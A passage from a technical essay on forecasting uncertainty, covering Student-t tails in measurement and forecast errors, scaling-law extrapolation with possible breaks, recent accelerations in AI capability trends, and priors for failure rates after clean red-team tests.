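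Bailey suggests that the tails come from the way researchers check their work. They look for inconsistencies, correct the errors they find, and publish when the remaining disagreements look ordinary. A check is likely to reveal a large error, but a few independent checks will still miss some. Suppose the possible sizes of systematic error, t, have a density that falls as 1/t^a, and that an error is published only if N independent checks all miss it. The published errors then closely follow a Student-t with ν = N − 1 + a, so a low ν corresponds to few effective checks. This model is plausible, but Bailey proposed it after seeing the distributions and did not count the checks in real experiments.

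Careful measurement can make the tails lighter. Six leading national laboratories' measurements of physical standards such as mass and length gave ν = 9.9, with an uncertainty of 2.6. Chemical analyses are harder, and the same laboratories' results had much heavier tails, with ν = 2.1.

A smaller study, *Lessons about likelihood functions from nuclear physics* (Hanson, 2007), compared 99 measurements of the lifetimes of five particles with modern reference values and estimated a similar ν of 2.6 ± 0.9. Hanson fitted ν together with a common multiplier for the stated uncertainties, so that uncertainties that were all too small by the same factor would not count as evidence of a heavy tail. The data favoured the Student-t over the normal by odds of about 55,000 to 1, but the odds fell to 42 to 1 when one measurement, 9.5 standard errors from the reference value, was left out.

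### Records of past forecasts

Extrapolating to a large training run differs from repeating a measurement in a second laboratory, because the run is at a scale that nobody has measured. Forecasts of energy use, population and the cost of technologies are a closer comparison, because the forecasters extended a trend and later learned the actual values.

*Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) examined past forecasts for more than 170 parts of the US energy sector and found that a normal distribution gave the wrong frequency of extreme outcomes. A triangular distribution did worse because it gives zero probability to values outside its range.

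*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) combined energy projections with the United Nations' 1973 population projections for 1985. The forecasters had published low and high values without probabilities. Shlyakhter assumed that each range had a 68% chance of containing the truth, so half the range equals one standard deviation. The forecast errors followed a curve with an exponential tail. With the parameter value that best fitted the population and energy data, the curve puts about 16% of errors above 5 of these standard deviations and 2.5% above 10.

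An exponential tail is lighter than any Student-t tail, but these data could not have shown a much heavier one. The analysis kept only the 114 of 164 countries in the population database whose miss was under 10 units, which removed the cases that would best distinguish an exponential from a power law. Much of the apparent tail could come from stated ranges that were too narrow. A normal distribution 3.5 times as wide as those ranges would also put about 15% of outcomes beyond 5 units, although it would put only 0.4% beyond 10.

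Later work on US energy forecasts supports the idea that the stated ranges were a large part of the problem. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) fitted normal distributions to earlier forecast errors for 18 quantities in the government's *Annual Energy Outlook*, then tested them on the outlooks from 2003 to 2014. For all 18, the normals scored significantly better than the government's published range of scenarios. Two methods that used normals were also best for more quantities than two that used the observed errors without assuming a shape.

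This result supports estimating the scale from past errors. It is weaker evidence for normal tails, because Kaack and colleagues did not test a Student-t, and their score mainly reflects the bulk of the distribution. They had only about 30 years of forecasts for each quantity, and they warn that a normal distribution may understate the probability of extreme errors.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) provides the closest test of the Student-t calculation. It models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is a constant trend plus a random shock. The trend and the typical size of the shocks, K, are estimated from the latest m yearly changes. The forecast error τ years ahead, divided by K√(τ + τ²/m), then follows a Student-t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The τ term comes from the accumulation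 of future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from uncertainty about the trend.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the data available at the time. They used m = 5, which gives ν = 4, as in the six-run ladder. The mean squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicted, but they were about twice as large, so a typical error was about 1.4 times the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to shocks that tend to continue in the same direction from one year to the next. After they increased the width to allow for this, a Student-t with ν = 4 fitted the pooled errors.

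They chose the strength of this effect to match the size of the errors, so the good fit is evidence about the distribution's shape but not its width. The effect estimated directly from the cost data was much weaker (0.25 rather than 0.63), and the Student-t did not fit with that value. Their test of fit also measured differences across the whole distribution, so it was not especially sensitive to the far tails.

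Farmer and Lafond also simulated heavy-tailed yearly shocks, with ν of 3 or 7. These increased the errors mainly over the first few years, because over longer periods many shocks add up and their sum is closer to normal. They concluded that there was little evidence for heavy tails, meaning tails heavier than those that estimating the variance already produces. A forecaster who ignored the uncertainty in K and used a normal distribution would have seen far more large misses than it predicted.

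A follow-up by Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, is closer still to a scaling law. An experience curve is a power law that relates a product's cost to the total number of units ever made. Lafond and colleagues derived the variance of the forecast error as

σ²(τ + (sum of future steps)²/(sum of squared past steps))

where a step is one year's change in the logarithm of cumulative production and σ is now the typical size of a yearly shock. The method worked reasonably well on 51 products.

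If errors accumulated in this way from one run of the six-run ladder to the next, the ladder would contain five steps of 0.5, and the target would be six more such steps beyond it. The variance would be 6 + 3²/1.25 = 13.2 times that of a single step, so the standard error would be 3.6 times the scatter of the steps, and ν would still be 4. There is less reason to expect errors to carry forward between separately trained runs than between yearly prices, but they could if the training recipe gradually became less suitable as models grew.

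### A misjudged scale can look like a low ν

These studies disagree less than they seem to. If a forecaster's standard errors are all too small by the same factor, the standardised errors (each miss divided by its stated standard error) follow a wider normal distribution. If the factor varies between forecasts, the pooled errors follow a mixture of normals, which has heavier tails. Shlyakhter, Hanson and Bailey all derive their heavy tails from this variation. The shape of the tails depends on how the factor varies. A factor with a normal tail gives Shlyakhter's exponential tail, while one that is occasionally enormous gives a Student-t.

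Variation that a forecaster could have accounted for can be mistaken for a heavy tail in the world itself. Suppose the errors in a set of past forecasts were normal, with scale 1 for half of them and scale 3 for the other half, perhaps because the second half looked much further ahead. The median absolute error of the pooled set is about 1.08, and 7.5% of the errors are more than four times that size. A Student-t with ν a little above 2 would match both figures. With ν = 2, it would put about 0.8% of errors beyond ±15, where the true proportion is about 3 in 10 million. Dividing each error by a standard error that includes the distance term would have removed most of the apparent tail.

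Bailey's data probably contain little of this kind of error, since the stated uncertainties were specific to each measurement and the centre of the distribution had roughly the right width. But people judged those uncertainties partly by experience, whereas a standard error from a regression formula includes no allowance for unknown problems, so it seems more likely to be too small in general. For a scaling law, it is sensible to correct the scale first and lower ν only if large misses remain too common.

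Direct evidence from AI forecasts covers only the centre of the error distribution. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses neural networks to predict models' later accuracy on benchmarks. The networks' 80% intervals contained 74.6% of outcomes for one version and 77.6% for another. If the errors were normal, intervals only 11% and 5% too narrow would produce those results. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) constructs 95% intervals for benchmark scores, and nearly all of them contained the observed score. Both papers' results are compatible with either ν = 3 or a normal distribution, since the two differ little at the 80% and 95% levels once the scale is right.

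### Setting ν and the scale from past errors

A forecaster with a record of past errors could in principle take the interval's limits directly from those errors. *Practical Scaling Laws* recommends doing this with conformal prediction, which sorts the runs along the axis of extrapolation, predicts held-out runs and uses the sizes of the errors to set the interval's width. The method doesn't assume any shape for the distribution, but it does assume that the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one. The number of past errors also limits the level the interval can reach. With 20 errors the highest level is 20/21, or about 95%, and a 99.9% interval would need 999. Describing rarer misses requires assuming a distribution, such as the Student-t.

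The following procedure estimates the scale from the middle of the record and ν from its edges.

1. Collect forecasts that somebody made before the outcome was known. If there are none, make them now by hiding the largest runs of old ladders and predicting them from the smaller ones.
2. Express each error on the log scale and divide it by the predictive standard error, s√h, that the forecaster would have calculated at the time.
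3. Find the median absolute value of these standardised errors. For a Student-t with ν = 4 it should be 0.74, and for a normal 0.67. The ratio of the observed median to the expected one is the factor by which to multiply future standard errors.
4. Count the errors that are more than four times the observed median, and compare the proportion with the table below.
5. Remove the largest error and repeat the count. If the conclusion changes, the record is too short to determine ν.

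The fourth step adapts a quick check that Hanson takes from the statistician John Tukey. The first column of figures gives the expected proportion of errors larger than four times the median absolute error. The other columns give the distance from the forecast to each limit of the interval, in multiples of that median.

| ν | Beyond 4 medians | 95% limit | 99% limit | 99.9% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
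| 2 | 8.2% | 5.3 | 12.2 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 5.5% | 4.2 | 7.6 | 16.9 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 3.7 | 6.2 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 1.9% | 3.2 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Normal | 0.7% | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

In Hanson's particle lifetimes, 6.6% of values fell in this outer region, which suggests a ν between 2 and 3 and agrees with the full fit. With a long record, fitting ν and the scale together by maximum likelihood uses the data better than counting, but the count is easy to check by hand.

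Suppose a developer has 20 standardised errors with a median absolute value of 1.1, and one of them exceeds 4.4. The scale factor is 1.1/0.74, or about 1.5. With ν = 3 or 4, about one error in 20 would be that large, so the developer has no reason to change ν. Applying the scale factor to the six-run forecast widens the 95% interval for the loss from 1.964–2.006 to 1.954–2.017.

The standardised errors already include the effect of estimating the scatter from a few runs. If the past ladders were as short as the new one, the ν from the record can be used unchanged. If the past ladders were short and the new one is long, some of the heaviness of the past tail came from poor estimates of s and will not recur. If the new ladder is shorter than the past ones, n − p may be lower than the ν from the record. The smaller of the two is then the better choice, because the heavier of two power-law tails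 dominates far from the centre.

It is usually best not to adjust the centre of the forecast. Kaack and colleagues found that correcting energy forecasts for their past bias made most of them worse. In Farmer and Lafond's data, costs fell more slowly than forecast over the longest periods, but the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

### When there are too few past errors

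Twenty errors are too few to determine ν. If ν were 3, there would be about a one in three chance that none of the 20 exceeded four times the median absolute error. If the errors were normal, the chance would be 87%, so seeing no such outliers favours the normal by less than three to one. With 100 errors, the chances are about 0.4% and 50%, which is enough to distinguish ν = 3 from a normal but not to rule out ν = 10, for which the chance is about 15%.

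Estimating the scale takes less data than estimating ν. With ten independent errors and ν = 3, the best possible estimate of the scale is typically off by about 30%, which changes the width of a 95% interval about as much as choosing between ν = 3 and ν = 10. With a short record, it therefore makes sense to estimate the scale from the data and fix ν in advance.

A reasonable default for ν is 3 or 4, or n − p if that is lower. This is close to the values for particle physics and medicine and to the Student-t that fitted technology costs, and far below the value of 10 that the best laboratories reached for physical standards. The ladder's residuals are a poor basis for choosing ν, as simulations by Ng and colleagues showed, and they contain none of the errors that appear only at the larger scale. Using ν = 3 unnecessarily has little effect on the centre of an estimate, increasing the typical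 error by about 4% in Hanson's simulations with 20 normally distributed measurements. It has a much larger effect on the edge of an interval, where the 99.9% limit in the table is more than three times as far out with ν = 3 as with a normal distribution.

Without past forecast errors, the scale factor also has to come from elsewhere. The technology forecasts needed intervals about 1.4 times as wide as the simple formula gave, and Bailey's fitted scales ranged from 0.9 to 1.6. Multiplying the regression standard error by 1.5 is therefore a defensible starting point, although nobody has tested it on large training runs. In the six-run example, a miss of 0.086 on the log10 scale, or about 22% of the excess loss, would then be a five-standard-error event with a probability of 0.0075.

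Hindcasts from the developer's own ladder can improve this guess only a little. Hiding the two largest of six runs leaves four to fit, with ν = 2, and tests a tenfold extrapolation at most. The two forecast errors also come from the same fitted line, so they are not independent. Farmer and Lafond had the same problem on a larger scale, because their 6,391 forecasts overlapped heavily. They simulated whole datasets under the model and repeated every forecast on each one, which shows how much the pooled errors vary by chance.

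If a decision is the same for ν = 3 and ν = 10, the forecaster can use either and say so. If it differs, a short record will not settle which value is right, so it is more honest to give the probability of the important outcome under both. Training an extra run between the ladder and the target will often help more than further work on ν. Adding a run at 10^22 to the six-run ladder would reduce √h from 2.30 to 1.59 and raise ν to 5, which would narrow the 99.9% interval by about 45%.

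## Allowing for the curve itself to be wrong

The intervals in the previous section assume that the fitted curve has the right form. Under that assumption, a forecast can miss only because of scatter, poorly estimated parameters or a misjudged scale. If the true curve bends beyond the largest run, the forecast will be wrong in a way that can't be detected from the residuals, and a heavier-tailed error distribution helps little.

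### A bend beyond the last run

A broken scaling law is a power law whose exponent changes at one or more points. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed the usual formula in 2022. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, write it as

y = c + a·x^−b · ∏ (1 + (x/eᵢ)^(1/sᵢ))^(−Δbᵢ·sᵢ)

Here y is the loss or error rate, x the resource and c the floor. Each break has a location eᵢ, a change in exponent Δbᵢ and a smoothness sᵢ. With a single break, the exponent is b when x is well below e and b + Δb when x is well above it.

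The six-run ladder from the previous section covers compute from 10^18 to 10^20.5, with a floor of 1.70 and an exponent of 0.15. Suppose a sharp break at 10^21 lowers the exponent to 0.10. All six runs lie below the break, so it does not affect the straight-line fit. The table compares the line's errors at higher compute with the regression standard error multiplied by the suggested factor of 1.5. Both are on the log10 scale of the excess loss.

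| Target compute | Error | Standard error | Error in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21.5 | 0.025 | 0.0114 | 2.2 |
| 10^22.5 | 0.075 | 0.0142 | 5.3 |
| 10^23.5 | 0.125 | 0.0173 | 7.2 |

At 10^23.5 the loss is 2.08 instead of the forecast 1.98. More runs between 10^18 and 10^20.5 would shrink the standard error, but the forecast would still be 0.10 too low.

All three errors have the same cause and the same sign. A Student-t error model treats each run's deviation from the curve as a separate draw, so it gives a very low probability to several large misses in the same direction. The model is also symmetric, while a particular mistake about the curve's form usually biases the forecast in one direction. If losses are approaching a floor, a power law fitted without one will eventually forecast losses that are too low. Treating a temporary flattening as the floor will make the forecasts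 too high.

### Many fits of the same form

Even when the form of the curve is fixed, the data may allow very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published ladders of 81 to 149 runs each, including Chinchilla's and one for Meta's Llama 3. They fitted the five-parameter Chinchilla law to each in the standard way, from a grid of 3,125 starting points. Then, among other parameter values that fitted at least as well, they searched for those that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the ladder's largest compute. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed between these two curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

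Part of this spread comes from the imperfect optimisation described earlier, and denser grids generally narrowed it. But Mlodozeniec and Frei used a local search to find the extremes, so the full range of equally good fits is at least as wide as the one they found.

Their synthetic example removes the optimisation problem. It uses ten runs between 10^17 and 10^21 operations with 2% noise, and a three-parameter curve with a floor. It produced the 74.6-fold gap in compute mentioned earlier.

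For this case they could calculate an envelope that provably contains every fit within 1% of the optimum. They rewrite the curve so that raising any parameter never lowers a prediction on the ladder. A box of parameter values then has its lowest predictions at one corner and its highest at the opposite corner. If an observed loss lies outside that range, every curve in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the range, and these misses give a lower bound on the fitting loss. The algorithm discards boxes whose bound is too high and splits the others. To find the upper edge of the envelope, it always takes the box with the highest possible prediction at the target, and stops when that box contains only near-optimal curves. It finds the lower edge the same way, starting from the lowest possible prediction.

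At 3 × 10^23 operations the envelope runs from 0.120 to 0.239. This is only a range, because the method does not assign probabilities to the curves inside it. The 1% threshold is a convention, so the envelope's edges are not limits at 95% or any other stated confidence level. If the errors had exponential tails of unknown scale, a standard 95% likelihood region for ten runs would include fits up to roughly 21% worse than the best.

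The envelope also contains only curves of one form, and in this example that form is wrong. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated the data from two power laws joined at 1.7 × 10^18, with an exponent of 0.47 before the join and 0.33 after it, and no floor. At 3 × 10^23 their formula gives a true loss of about 0.045, well under half the envelope's lower edge. The fitted form can flatten only by approaching a floor, so every near-optimal fit uses a floor to match the change of slope and forecasts too high a loss.

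A careful forecaster could have noticed this misfit by repeating a few runs with new random seeds to measure the noise. The best-fitting loss implies an average absolute residual of about 6%, while 2% noise alone would produce about 1.6%. If the curve broke beyond the last run, the residuals would not show it.

### A prior made of curves with breaks

Lee and colleagues put the uncertainty about the curve into the prior. They use a prior-data fitted network, a transformer trained on synthetic datasets. For each dataset, they draw a curve from the prior, add noise, show the network the early points and train it to give a high probability to the later ones. With enough training, the network's output approximates the Bayesian predictive distribution for that prior. The researchers only have to sample from the prior, so they don't need a formula for its density.

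Lee and colleagues drew 1.6 million curves from three families. Curves in the first and simplest family fall without a break. Curves in the second also fall throughout, but have one to three breaks at random places, with a newly drawn curve for each segment. Curves in the third fall, rise and fall again. This pattern, called double descent, occurs in some models' test error as the model or dataset grows.

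They compared the network with several fixed curve forms, each fitted by Bayesian methods with normal errors. The score is the average log predictive density at the points to be forecast, so higher is better. A lead of 1 means the density is about 2.7 times as high at a typical point.

| Method | Image classification (72 curves) | Language tasks (44) | Language model collection (192) | Double descent (16) |
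|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest power law | 1.93 | 1.73 | 1.33 | −10.56 |
| Power law with a flat start | 3.02 | 2.22 | 1.79 | −0.26 |
| Broken scaling law | 2.92 | 2.53 | 2.73 | 1.25 |
| Network trained on curves with breaks | 3.33 | 2.77 | 2.79 | 2.57 |

On the double-descent curves, the network leads the simplest power law by 13.1, which means it assigns a typical point about 500,000 times the probability density. Most of that lead comes from the curve rather than the error distribution, since a broken scaling law with normal errors leads the same power law by 11.8.

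Normal errors exaggerate the penalty for a wrong curve. The penalty on this score for a miss of five standard errors is 12.5 under a normal distribution but only about 5 under a Student-t with ν = 4. Lee and colleagues did not test the fixed curves with Student-t errors. Doing so would probably have made the worst scores much less extreme without moving the forecasts closer to the truth.

Simpler models did as well or better on some tasks. For machine translation, the power law with a flat start scored 3.09 against the network's 2.80. For language modelling, the broken scaling law scored 3.97 against 3.74. On the large collection of language model curves, an older network trained on smooth learning curves matched the new one at 2.80. Lee and colleagues suspect that the translation and language modelling curves are so simple that a prior that includes double descent is a distraction.

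The researchers also tested the prior without breaks or rising segments. Removing both raised the network's score on the language tasks from 2.77 to 2.92 but lowered it on double descent from 2.57 to 1.20. Allowing for breaks therefore reduced the score slightly on curves that had none and raised it much more on curves that did. However, the researchers adjusted the prior by hand until its samples looked like real curves. If those real curves included the test curves, the gains on new data may be smaller.

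They also measured calibration by the average squared gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, where lower is better. The network scored 0.051, 0.115, 0.062 and 0.083, in the order of the table's columns, and the broken scaling law scored 0.077, 0.124, 0.099 and 0.207. The power law with a flat start did best on images, at 0.038, though its score varied widely between repeats.

These numbers look poor, since an average squared gap of 0.083 corresponds to a typical gap of 29 percentage points. Shared errors could explain much of this. If all the points on a curve miss together and the score is calculated curve by curve, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.17. The score also combines all confidence levels, so it is of little use for judging the far tails.

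For tail forecasts, the most important choice in this prior is to exclude later breaks from the training data when the last observed segment is falling. Lee and colleagues excluded them because almost anything could follow such a break, and allowing for it would produce very wide intervals and poor average scores. If the last segment is rising, the network predicts that the curve will turn down again.

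A developer's ladder nearly always ends on a falling segment. The network's interval for the next large run is therefore conditional on no further break, and the forecaster has to account for the chance of one separately. If there is a 10% chance of a break that would push the loss outside the interval, a nominal 99% interval covers about 89% of outcomes.

### Averaging two curves

Averaging over curve forms is a direct way to include that probability. The forecaster gives each form a prior weight, then updates it using the probability that the form gave to the observed runs, averaged over the form's possible parameters. The forecast is the weighted average of the forms' predictive distributions.

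Suppose the forecaster with six runs gives 80% weight to the straight line and 20% to the line that bends at 10^21. The two lines are identical over the range of the ladder, so the data don't change the weights. At 10^23.5, the straight line forecasts a loss of 1.98 and the bent line forecasts 2.08. Each forecast has a Student-t predictive distribution with ν = 4 and the widened standard error of 0.0173. The last row of the table is a single Student-t centred on the straight line's forecast and wide enough to give the same probability of a loss above 2.05 as the weighted average of the two distributions.

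| Forecast | Below 1.93 | 1.93 to 2.02 | 2.02 to 2.05 | Above 2.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line only | 0.3% | 98% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Average of the two curves | 0.3% | 78% | 2.4% | 19% |
| One Student-t, 5.4 times as wide | 19% | 51% | 11% | 19% |

The average has two peaks, with little probability between them. Its 95% interval runs from 1.96 to 2.10, or from about 0.03 below the main forecast to 0.12 above it. The single wide Student-t has a wider interval, from 1.86 to 2.21. It also assigns a 19% probability to a loss below 1.93, which neither curve supports.

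Lowering ν instead of widening the scale does not solve the problem. A Cauchy distribution with the original scale puts only 6% of its probability above 2.05, less than a third of what the average puts there.

If the forecaster doesn't know where a break would occur, the second peak spreads out. If the break has the same 20% weight but could fall anywhere between 10^20.5 and 10^23.5 on the log scale, the distribution has one peak and a long shoulder towards higher losses. The probability of a loss above 2.05 is then about 8%. A break that raised the exponent would add a shoulder towards lower losses.

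Averaging the curves themselves would instead give a single forecast of about 2.00 and hide the disagreement between them. Some earlier methods for extrapolating learning curves combine several families in this way, although a Bayesian version can still express uncertainty through the coefficients. A method can also be called "probabilistic" without allowing for a wrong form. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, model the law as one straight line on logarithmic scales with normal errors, though they note that its fitted form depends on the range of compute.

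The probability of a loss above 2.05 depends almost entirely on the weight given to the bent line. If that weight is 5% instead of 20%, the probability is about 5%. Changing ν from 4 to 10 would matter far less. The weight cannot be estimated from the ladder, so it has to come from how often similar trends have broken in the past.

### A trend that doubled its pace

Some trends in AI capability over time have broken recently. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining research at the developer Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates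 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A straight line fitted to the earlier period would have forecast one year's worth of progress, at the old pace, for the year to October 2026. Actual progress was about 1.9 years' worth. If the new pace was steady, the line was about 0.45 years behind after six months and 0.9 years behind after twelve, so it consistently underestimated progress, and by more the further ahead it forecast.

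The less the scores scatter around the line, the more surprising such a miss would have seemed. Public scores allow a similar calculation for an earlier change. Epoch AI lists record scores on its index for models that do not reason at length before answering. The six records from May 2024 to early February 2025 rise by about 10 points a year, with a residual scatter of only 0.54 points. Extending the line to 18 November 2025 gives a score of 144.3, with a 95% Student-t interval from 141.1 to 147.5. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model, on that date, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives it a score of 154.0.

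The score was 8.5 standard errors above the forecast. A score that high has a probability of about one in 10^17 under a normal distribution and about one in 1,900 under a Student-t with ν = 4. The Student-t is much less wrong, but it is still centred on the wrong trend. A forecaster who had put a 20% weight on the pace doubling from February 2025 would have given that score a probability of about one in 50.

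This comparison is a harsh test of the straight line, because it extrapolates from one kind of model and checks the forecast against another. The smooth rise in the six scores gave no sign of this change, but developers had already released reasoning models by February 2025, so an attentive forecaster had reason to give some weight to a faster trend.

The same Epoch AI page reports a 90% acceleration in its index beginning in April 2024, about when METR's baseline period begins. Together with METR's finding, that makes two near-doublings in roughly five years. If such changes occurred at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next year would be about 33%. Two events are very little evidence, so the 95% interval for that chance runs from 5% to 76%. People also looked for these breaks because they suspected them, and the two findings concern different sets of models. This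 record is too weak to set the weight precisely, but it is a good reason to make the weight more than zero. It also doesn't show how often loss curves break as compute grows. At least one loss forecast over a 300-fold range of compute, by Marin Community, was very accurate.

The 95% interval for the size of the latest break does not capture all the uncertainty, because it assumes one way of analysing the data. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Both 1.1 and 1.4 lie outside the interval. METR allowed for this and would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

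Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the choice of curve more directly. It fitted four measures of capability with eight forms, including a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It repeatedly fitted each form to earlier data and measured the errors on later models, mainly those from the next six months. The separate lines did best overall on three measures, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the line for other models. Several accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

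A forecaster could average over the forms that pass such a test, but six-month errors are a poor basis for weighting them in a forecast several years ahead. Curves that are nearly identical over six months can be far apart after several years. A hyperbola with even a small weight would dominate the upper tail as the forecast neared the date when the hyperbola goes to infinity.

The same disagreement applies to forecasts from late 2026. The new pace could continue, fall back or increase further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, expects a further increase by default, because more capable models would speed up the research that improves them. Measured in years of progress at the old rate, the coming year would bring 1.9 if the present pace continued, 1.0 if it fell back to the old one, and 3.8 if it doubled again. A Student-t centred on 1.9 would make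 0 and 3.8 equally likely, although a complete halt and a second doubling have quite different causes.

Better weights would require a record of forecasts published in advance with stated intervals and later compared with the outcomes. METR's interval doesn't qualify because it describes a change that had already happened, and Epoch AI's test doesn't because it evaluates single-valued predictions. Without such a record, a forecaster can treat the weight like an uncertain ν and report the result for several values, such as weights of 5%, 20% and 33% on a break.

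## Choosing a prior for a failure rate when few or no failures were seen

When a model passes every test, the tester has only a count of zero to learn from, whereas a developer fitting a scaling law has residuals. The tests put an upper bound on the failure rate, but below that bound the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior.

### The rule of three

The usual upper bound on a failure rate is the value of p at which the chance of no failures in n independent tests, (1 − p)^n, drops to 5%:

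(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is close to −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.0030. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that a tester needs 2,995 clean tests to get the bound below one in 1,000.

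The 95% confidence level means that if many testers ran tests of the same fixed size, at most 5% of them would report a bound below the true rate. *Two Conformal Constructions* states that the bound is neither a posterior probability for the rate nor a prediction that no errors will occur. A tester who uses the results to decide when to stop needs a sequential method instead.

Tests that find no failures don't provide a useful lower bound on the failure rate to go with the upper bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the exact method can only give a lower bound of zero when a sample contains no harmful outputs.

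### Two Beta priors and the next million uses

Assigning probabilities to values of the failure rate p requires a prior. A beta distribution is the convenient choice. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1)·(1 − p)^(b−1), and the likelihood of f failures in n tests is proportional to p^f·(1 − p)^(n−f). Multiplying the two gives another beta distribution, with parameters a + f and b + n − f. The prior's a and b therefore act like counts of failures and passes from earlier, imaginary tests.

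The uniform prior is a beta distribution with a = b = 1, and the Jeffreys prior is one with a = b = 1/2. The Jeffreys prior comes from a rule that gives equivalent priors whether it is applied to the rate, its logarithm or its logit. It puts 0.6% of its probability on rates below one in 10,000, compared with 0.01% for the uniform prior.

After n clean tests, the posterior mean is a/(n + a + b). The chance of no failures in the next m uses is the average of (1 − p)^m over the posterior. Under the uniform prior this is exactly (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), and for other values of a it is close to (n/(n + m))^a. The results for 1,000 clean tests and a million further uses are as follows.

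| Prior | Mean rate | 95% upper bound | Chance of no failure in the next million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 0.001 |
| Jeffreys | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.03 |

With a uniform prior and no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is practically the same as the rule of three's 3/n. Anyone who reads the rule of three as "95% probability that the rate is below 3/n" has in effect assumed a uniform prior.

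The last column shows why a single plugged-in rate is a poor basis for prediction. Plugging in the observed rate of zero makes a million trials without a failure certain. Plugging in 0.001, the posterior mean under the uniform prior, gives a chance of 0.999^1,000,000, or about 10^−435, while averaging over the whole posterior gives about 0.001. The mean gives the right expected number of failures, about 1,000, but far too low a chance of none, because nearly all failure-free sets of a million trials come from rates far below the mean. The posterior probability of a rate below one in a million is also about 0.001.

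### A flat prior on the logarithm

A log-uniform prior, which gives every power of ten the same probability, has no valid posterior when no failures were seen. The prior seems natural for a rate that could be one in 100 or one in a billion, and its density is proportional to 1/p. After n tests without a failure, the posterior would be proportional to (1 − p)^n/p. The area under that curve is infinite because each further power of ten towards zero adds about 2.3, without end.

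After a single failure, the log-uniform prior gives a posterior that can be normalized. The failure multiplies the likelihood by p, which cancels the prior's 1/p and leaves a posterior proportional to (1 − p)^(n−1). The uniform prior gives almost the same posterior after no failures, which shows how pessimistic it is about rare events. *First time seeing a rare event*, a blog post, gives a 95% interval from about 0.1/n to 4.7/n under the Jeffreys prior when the first failure occurs on the nth observation.

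Analysts who want to use a log-uniform prior when they have seen no failures have to choose a floor, the lowest rate they consider possible. The floor then has an important effect on the estimate. These figures again assume 1,000 tests with no failures.

| Floor of the log-uniform prior | Mean rate | 95% upper bound | Chance of no failure in the next million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.00016 | 0.0008 | 0.035 |
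| One in a billion | 0.00008 | 0.0004 | 0.48 |
| One in a trillion | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 0.66 |

No feasible test could tell an analyst whether a floor of one in a billion or one in a trillion is right.

### What clean tests leave untouched

Clean tests shrink the prior's upper tail but not its lower one. Whatever the prior, 1,000 clean tests cut the odds of a failure rate above 1 in 100, relative to a rate below 1 in 10,000, by a factor of at least about 21,000. They change the odds between a rate of 1 in 100,000 and a rate of 1 in 10 million by only about 1%.

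*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures this loss of information by comparing each failure rate with half that rate. A run of 520 prompts with no failures multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.001 rather than 0.0005 by 0.77. Halving those odds would take 1,386 prompts without a failure, and halving the odds of 0.00001 against 0.000005 would take 138,629.

The chance of seeing no failures in m future uses depends on the probability given to failure rates near 1/m. If m is much larger than the number of tests, n, the test results hardly change the shape of the prior at those rates, so its lower tail largely determines that chance. The expected number of failures depends much more on rates near 1/n, which are roughly the lowest the tests could rule out. Two analysts with different priors could therefore agree closely on the expected number of failures but disagree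 widely on the chance of having any.

A heavier lower tail makes the forecast more optimistic because it gives more weight to very low failure rates. Suppose an analyst's prior for the base-10 logarithm of the rate is centred on −5 (a rate of 0.00001), has a scale of 0.5, and excludes rates above 1. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the chance of no failures in the next million is about 3% if the prior is normal and 7% if it is a Student-t with ν = 3. In a loss forecast, a heavier tail increases the chance of a bad surprise, but here it also increases the chance of seeing no failures.

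### Three failures in 300 tests

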